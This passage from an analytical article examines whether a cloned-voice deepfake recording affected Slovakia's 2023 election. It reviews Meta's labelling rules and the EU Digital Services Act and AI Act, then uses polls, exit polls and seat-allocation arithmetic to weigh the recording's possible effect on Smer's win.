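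Meta adopted much of this in April 2024. It announced that it would label AI-generated video, audio and images when it detected standard technical markers or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. It could add a more prominent label to altered media that posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. It also said it would stop removing videos solely under the old policy from July 2024. If someone posted the Slovak recording on Facebook under these rules, the still photographs would no longer matter. Meta would probably add a prominent label, but it would need another reason to delete the post.

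A similar case arose in Iraqi Kurdistan shortly before the region's parliamentary election in October 2024. A media outlet linked to one of the two main parties posted an audio clip on Facebook in which two leading politicians of the other party supposedly discussed rigging the vote. By then Meta's rule covered audio, but as in Slovakia, some copies of the clip went without a label. The Oversight Board objected to this in its 2025 decision. Meta had told the Board that it could automatically identify and label only static images, not video or audio.

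The other remedy from 2023, outside fact-checking, depends on Meta's willingness to keep paying for it, because no EU law obliges the company to employ fact-checkers such as AFP in Slovakia. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, but left it running elsewhere for the time being.

### What EU law would add now

When the recording appeared, the Digital Services Act had applied to the largest platforms only since late August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes, including audio, as one possible measure. It does not ban deepfakes or set a deadline in hours for dealing with them. Telegram was not subject to these stricter duties in 2023, and it had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which X left that May.

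The Council for Media Services has since become Slovakia's coordinator under the Digital Services Act, which gives its contact with the platforms a firmer legal basis. It can also grant organisations trusted flagger status, which obliges platforms to prioritise their notices. This priority applies only to illegal content, so the Slovak prosecutor's first response to Tódová's complaint, that there was no recognisable offence, would matter for removal too. However, content that violates civil law also counts as illegal.

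The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from August 2026. It does not cover people who only share a deepfake, as Harabin and Marček did. The Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Such a mark could help a platform recognise a cloned voice automatically, if the forger's software added one and it survived editing and compression.

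Enforcement still lags behind these rules. The Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026) found that AI videos with invented political statements could appear on platforms unobstructed, and that some ran as paid advertisements despite restrictions on political advertising. The disclosure duty will be easiest to enforce against people who publish under their own names. Viewers must be notified by the time they first encounter the deepfake, so the duty would plainly apply to a party such as Republika, whose disclaimers came late in its videos. An anonymous forger who wants listeners to believe a recording has no reason to comply, and the authorities would have to find him before they could punish him.

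## Whether it affected Fico's win

Smer won 681,017 votes (22.94 percent) and PS won 533,136 (17.96 percent), according to the election commission's official record, *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (2023). That gave Smer 42 of the 150 seats and PS 32. No evidence shows that the recording decided this result. Much of the suspicion that it did rests on the mistaken belief that Šimečka led in the polls, and on exit polls, which cannot measure the recording's effect.

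### The last polls before the recording

The race was close and most polls had Smer ahead, although even *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an essay that warns against overrating the recording, says Šimečka lost "despite leading in the polls". For *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023), Focus interviewed 1,017 people between 22 and 26 September. Smer had 18.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15.3 to 20.8) and PS had 16.6 percent (14.0 to 19.3). The intervals overlap too much for this poll alone to show who was leading.

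Six other agencies also finished their last polls before Harabin posted the recording:

| Agency | Interviews, September 2023 | Smer (%) | PS (%) | Smer's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25–26 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 22–26 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| AKO | 20–26 | 17.7 | 18.0 | −0.3 |
| Ipsos | 22–25 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| SANEP | 17–25 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 6.5 |
| NMS | 21–24 | 19.4 | 19.7 | −0.3 |
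| Polis Slovakia | 16–20 | 24.4 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| Average | | 20.4 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Election result | 30 | 22.9 | 18.0 | 5.0 |

PS finished almost exactly at its polling average, while Smer beat its own by about 2.6 points. If the recording had driven many voters away from PS, the party would probably have finished below its polls, unless it was gaining as many voters elsewhere. That is possible, because Smer's lead over PS in Focus polls shrank from 5.5 points in late June to 1.4 in late September. Perhaps PS would have overtaken Smer without the recording.

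A simpler explanation is that the polls had been missing some Smer voters all along. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, summarises an analysis by the daily Sme, which found that all agencies underestimated Smer because some of its anti-system voters apparently refuse to talk to pollsters. This fits five agencies, but Polis Slovakia overestimated Smer and SANEP was nearly right.

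In *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, a study of election deepfakes in 11 countries, Łabuz and Nehring (2026) note that most Slovak polls predicted a Smer win and that PS did not lose significant support in the last days of the campaign. The polls cannot establish the second point for the final two days, because the interviews ended before the recording appeared.

### Why the exit polls had PS first

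Šimečka's party, PS, led Fico's Smer in both exit polls. Focus, which approached 20,000 voters for TV Markíza, had PS on 23.5 percent and Smer on 21.9, according to The Slovak Spectator. Median, which surveyed 16,805 voters for the public broadcaster RTVS, had PS on 20.0 percent and Smer on 19.1. Smer moved ahead as votes were counted overnight.

The gap between the exit polls and the count measures the error in the exit polls, not the effect of the recording, because exit polls question people who have already voted. If the recording had persuaded 50,000 PS supporters to vote for Smer, they would have told the interviewers that they had voted for Smer, and a perfect exit poll would still have matched the count.

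*Beyond the deepfake hype* attributes the polling error partly to distrustful Fico supporters refusing to cooperate with pollsters. It cites an article in the newspaper Hospodárske noviny in which the director of the pollster Focus admitted that the agency had made a mistake. In The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023), Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of PS, similarly said that many Fico voters expected a rigged election, believed the pollsters were part of the conspiracy and refused to talk to them.

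Refusals by Smer voters cannot explain the whole error, though. The Focus exit poll put Smer only one point too low but PS 5.5 points too high. If refusals had lowered Smer from 22.9 to 21.9 percent, PS would have risen only from 18.0 to about 18.2. PS voters must have been overrepresented for some other reason too. They may have been more willing to answer, or Focus may have picked too many polling stations where PS was strong. Median's errors fit the refusal theory better, because Median put Smer 3.8 points too low and PS 2 points too high.

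Slovak exit polls had also been badly wrong long before voice cloning was possible. In 2010 they missed Smer's result by 6 to 7 points, which the political scientist Kevin Deegan-Krause called "quite shocking" in an interview with The Slovak Spectator (2010). In 1998, as Remiaš (1998) reported in *Election polls wide of mark*, an exit poll gave the opposition SDK more than 30 percent and Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's HZDS less than 23, but the HZDS narrowly won.

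### Reasons to think it had an effect

The recording still had several things in its favour. It came out two days before a close election, and people whom some voters knew and trusted shared it as genuine. Many listeners were also ready to believe its story of election fraud. *Forward to the Past*, by Šenk and Nikolic, uses a July 2023 survey of about 1,000 Slovaks in which more than half expected some form of election fraud. Nearly 60 percent said the media lied, so a denial from Denník N would not have reassured everyone.

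Estimates of how many voters were still undecided differ. The Dial reports, without giving a source, that 30 percent were undecided a week before the recording spread. In the last Focus poll, only 3.2 percent of respondents planned to vote but had not chosen a party. Another 25.1 percent said they would "probably" vote, so The Dial's figure may include people who had chosen a party but were not sure they would vote. If so, few people were still choosing a party, but many were unsure whether to vote, and the recording might have pushed them to vote or stay at home.

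Some people think the recording pushed Šimečka's opponents to vote. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told The Times that it spread particularly in Telegram channels that usually support Smer. People in those channels were unlikely to vote for PS anyway, but some who had not planned to vote might have done so after hearing the claim that PS was buying votes. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of Demagog thought the fakes may have had this effect.

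In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi asserts that the recording played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters. Afifi also calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical, because the data were not available when the paper was written in early 2024. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper does not test it.

Opinions within PS differed. Valášek said the party's own analysis suggested it had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. If the forgers had hoped to discourage people from voting PS, he said, the recording "just hasn't had that effect". Šimečka told Devine and colleagues that the recording "probably had some effect", but that there was no way to know whether it changed the outcome. Both could be right if the recording didn't discourage PS supporters but led some of their opponents to vote.

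The strongest claim is in the subheading of The Dial's article, which says that a digitally altered video "swung" the election. The article itself says that nobody can definitively gauge the fake's influence.

A survey could have helped show whether the recording affected the result by asking Slovaks whether they had heard it before voting, whether they believed it and what they did next. No such survey seems to have been published. Šenk and Nikolic used a survey that took place two months too early. Even with a good survey, it would have been hard to separate cause from effect, because people who already disliked Šimečka were more likely both to hear the recording and to believe it.

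### Other explanations for Smer's win

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracies, judged that the recording and the Russian and Hungarian interference around the vote likely had a marginal impact. It did not measure that impact, but other factors can explain Smer's win. Smer led PS in every Focus poll of 2023. It promised stability and social security after three years of feuding governments, and almost 60 percent of Slovaks in the data used by Šenk and Nikolic said they found it hard to get by.

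*Beyond the deepfake hype* puts more weight on attitudes that had formed over years than on the recording. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Websites and social media accounts had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010, and had cast doubt on the Slovak elections of 2019 and 2020. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother.

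A feeling of Slavic kinship evidently does not always translate into support for Moscow. In the survey used by Šenk and Nikolic, only 18.5 percent saw Russia as a close partner, compared with 48 percent for the EU, and more people wanted Ukraine to win the war than wanted Russia to. Kinship more often translated into support among Smer's voters, 60 percent of whom saw Russia as Slovakia's most important partner.

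These explanations do not rule out an effect, because the same distrust that helped Fico also made the recording more believable. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik argue against researchers who play down deepfakes because most people see little false content online. Studies with that finding often cover only a few countries, and Slovaks, who trust the news very little, probably see more false content than average. A small group of believers can have outsized political influence, as the QAnon conspiracy movement did in the United States. And since Slovak politicians spread falsehoods themselves, a count of online views may miss much of the audience. None of this shows that the recording changed anyone's vote.

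### How many votes it would have taken

Smer finished 147,881 votes ahead of PS in the official count. A voter who switches from PS to Smer changes the gap by two votes, because PS loses one and Smer gains one. To have deprived PS of first place through switching alone, the recording must have moved at least 73,941 voters, just over half the gap.

The counted views on Facebook, one viral Instagram post and Harabin's Telegram channel total roughly 143,000. Even if each view came from a different voter who heard the recording before the election, more than half of those voters would have had to switch from PS to Smer to account for Smer's lead.

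A larger hidden audience, such as the "hundreds of thousands" that Daniel Milo estimated, supports the claim that the recording decided the election less than its size suggests. If 300,000 voters heard the recording and they were a cross-section of the electorate, only about 60,000 would have been planning to vote for PS. Even if the recording had moved all 60,000 to Smer, Smer would still have come first without their votes. If every voter in the country had heard it, about one in eight PS supporters would have had to switch to Smer for the recording to change which party came first. Given the channels in which the recording spread, the real audience probably included fewer PS supporters than a cross-section would.

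An effect on turnout is more plausible, but it would have had to involve more people, because a PS supporter who stays at home or an extra Smer supporter who votes changes the gap by only one vote. If the recording's only effect was to mobilise Smer voters, it would have had to bring out at least 147,881 of them to account for the party's lead, more than one in five of its voters. Turnout was 68.51 percent, the highest since 2002 according to The Slovak Spectator. A general loss of interest in voting is therefore unlikely, though some PS supporters may still have stayed at home.

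A smaller shift could have changed who was able to govern. Fico formed a coalition with Hlas, the party of former prime minister Peter Pellegrini, and the ultranationalist Slovak National Party (SNS). Together they had 79 seats, three more than the 76 needed for a majority.

Slovakia is a single nationwide constituency and allocates seats by the largest remainder method with a Hagenbach-Bischoff quota, as the Electoral Bulletins of the European Union explain. To get the quota, officials add up the votes of all parties that passed the threshold and divide by 151, one more than the number of seats. In 2023 this came to about 16,370 votes. A party gets one seat for every full quota, and any seats left over go to the parties with the largest remainders. Applied to other vote totals, the same method gives these approximate requirements:

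| Change from the actual result | For PS to finish first | For Smer, Hlas and SNS to lose their majority |
|---|---|---|
| Smer voters choose PS instead | 73,941 | 49,400 |
| Smer voters stay at home | 147,882 | 66,500 |
| More PS supporters vote | 147,882 | 90,000 |

If just 276 Smer voters had chosen PS instead, PS would have won one more seat and Smer one fewer. The recording could easily have shifted that many votes, but Fico's coalition would still have kept its majority, with 78 of 150 seats.

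### Small parties near the threshold

The smallest shift that could have blocked Fico's coalition was from Smer to the far-right party Republika. Republika got 4.75 percent of the valid votes, 7,296 votes short of the 5 percent needed to enter parliament. If that many Smer voters had chosen Republika instead, it would have entered parliament and left Smer, Hlas and SNS with only 73 seats. The Slovak Spectator reported on election night that Hlas had ruled out a coalition with Republika.

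A recording with more than 100,000 views could plausibly have changed a few thousand votes, but it is unclear whether that would have helped or hurt Fico. It may have helped him get his majority by persuading Republika supporters to unite behind Smer as the party most able to stop Šimečka. But if it brought out more far-right voters, some of them probably voted for Republika, which would have brought that party closer to depriving Fico of his majority.

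Republika's decline is weak evidence for the first possibility, because it began months before the audio appeared. The party fell from 9.7 percent in a Focus poll in May to 7.7 percent in late September. Smer had also become more attractive to far-right voters during the campaign.

SNS cleared the threshold for entering parliament by 18,600 votes. If it had fallen short, Smer and Hlas together would have had about 73 seats and needed another partner for a majority. Exit polls differed on whether SNS would get in.

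### Hlas chose the government

The election result did not guarantee Fico's return to power. PS, Hlas, the Christian Democratic Movement and the liberal party SaS together had 82 seats, three more than the coalition that eventually governed. Observers counted three or four plausible coalitions, according to The Slovak Spectator (2023). The day after the vote, Šimečka said he respected Smer's win but still saw a way to form a government, Reuters reported.

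In 2010 Smer also came first, but most parties refused to work with Fico and he did not become prime minister. In 2023 President Čaputová gave him the first chance to form a government, as presidents usually do with the leader of the winning party. Pellegrini negotiated with both sides. PS offered Hlas the post of prime minister, but Hlas turned it down on 10 October and signed a coalition agreement with Smer and SNS the next day.

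First place may have given Fico more leverage in the coalition talks. But Hlas had split from Smer only three years earlier, and Šenk and Nikolic describe the two parties as having much the same people and programme, and similar voters. Pellegrini might well have chosen Fico even if PS had finished first, as long as Smer, Hlas and SNS still had a majority.
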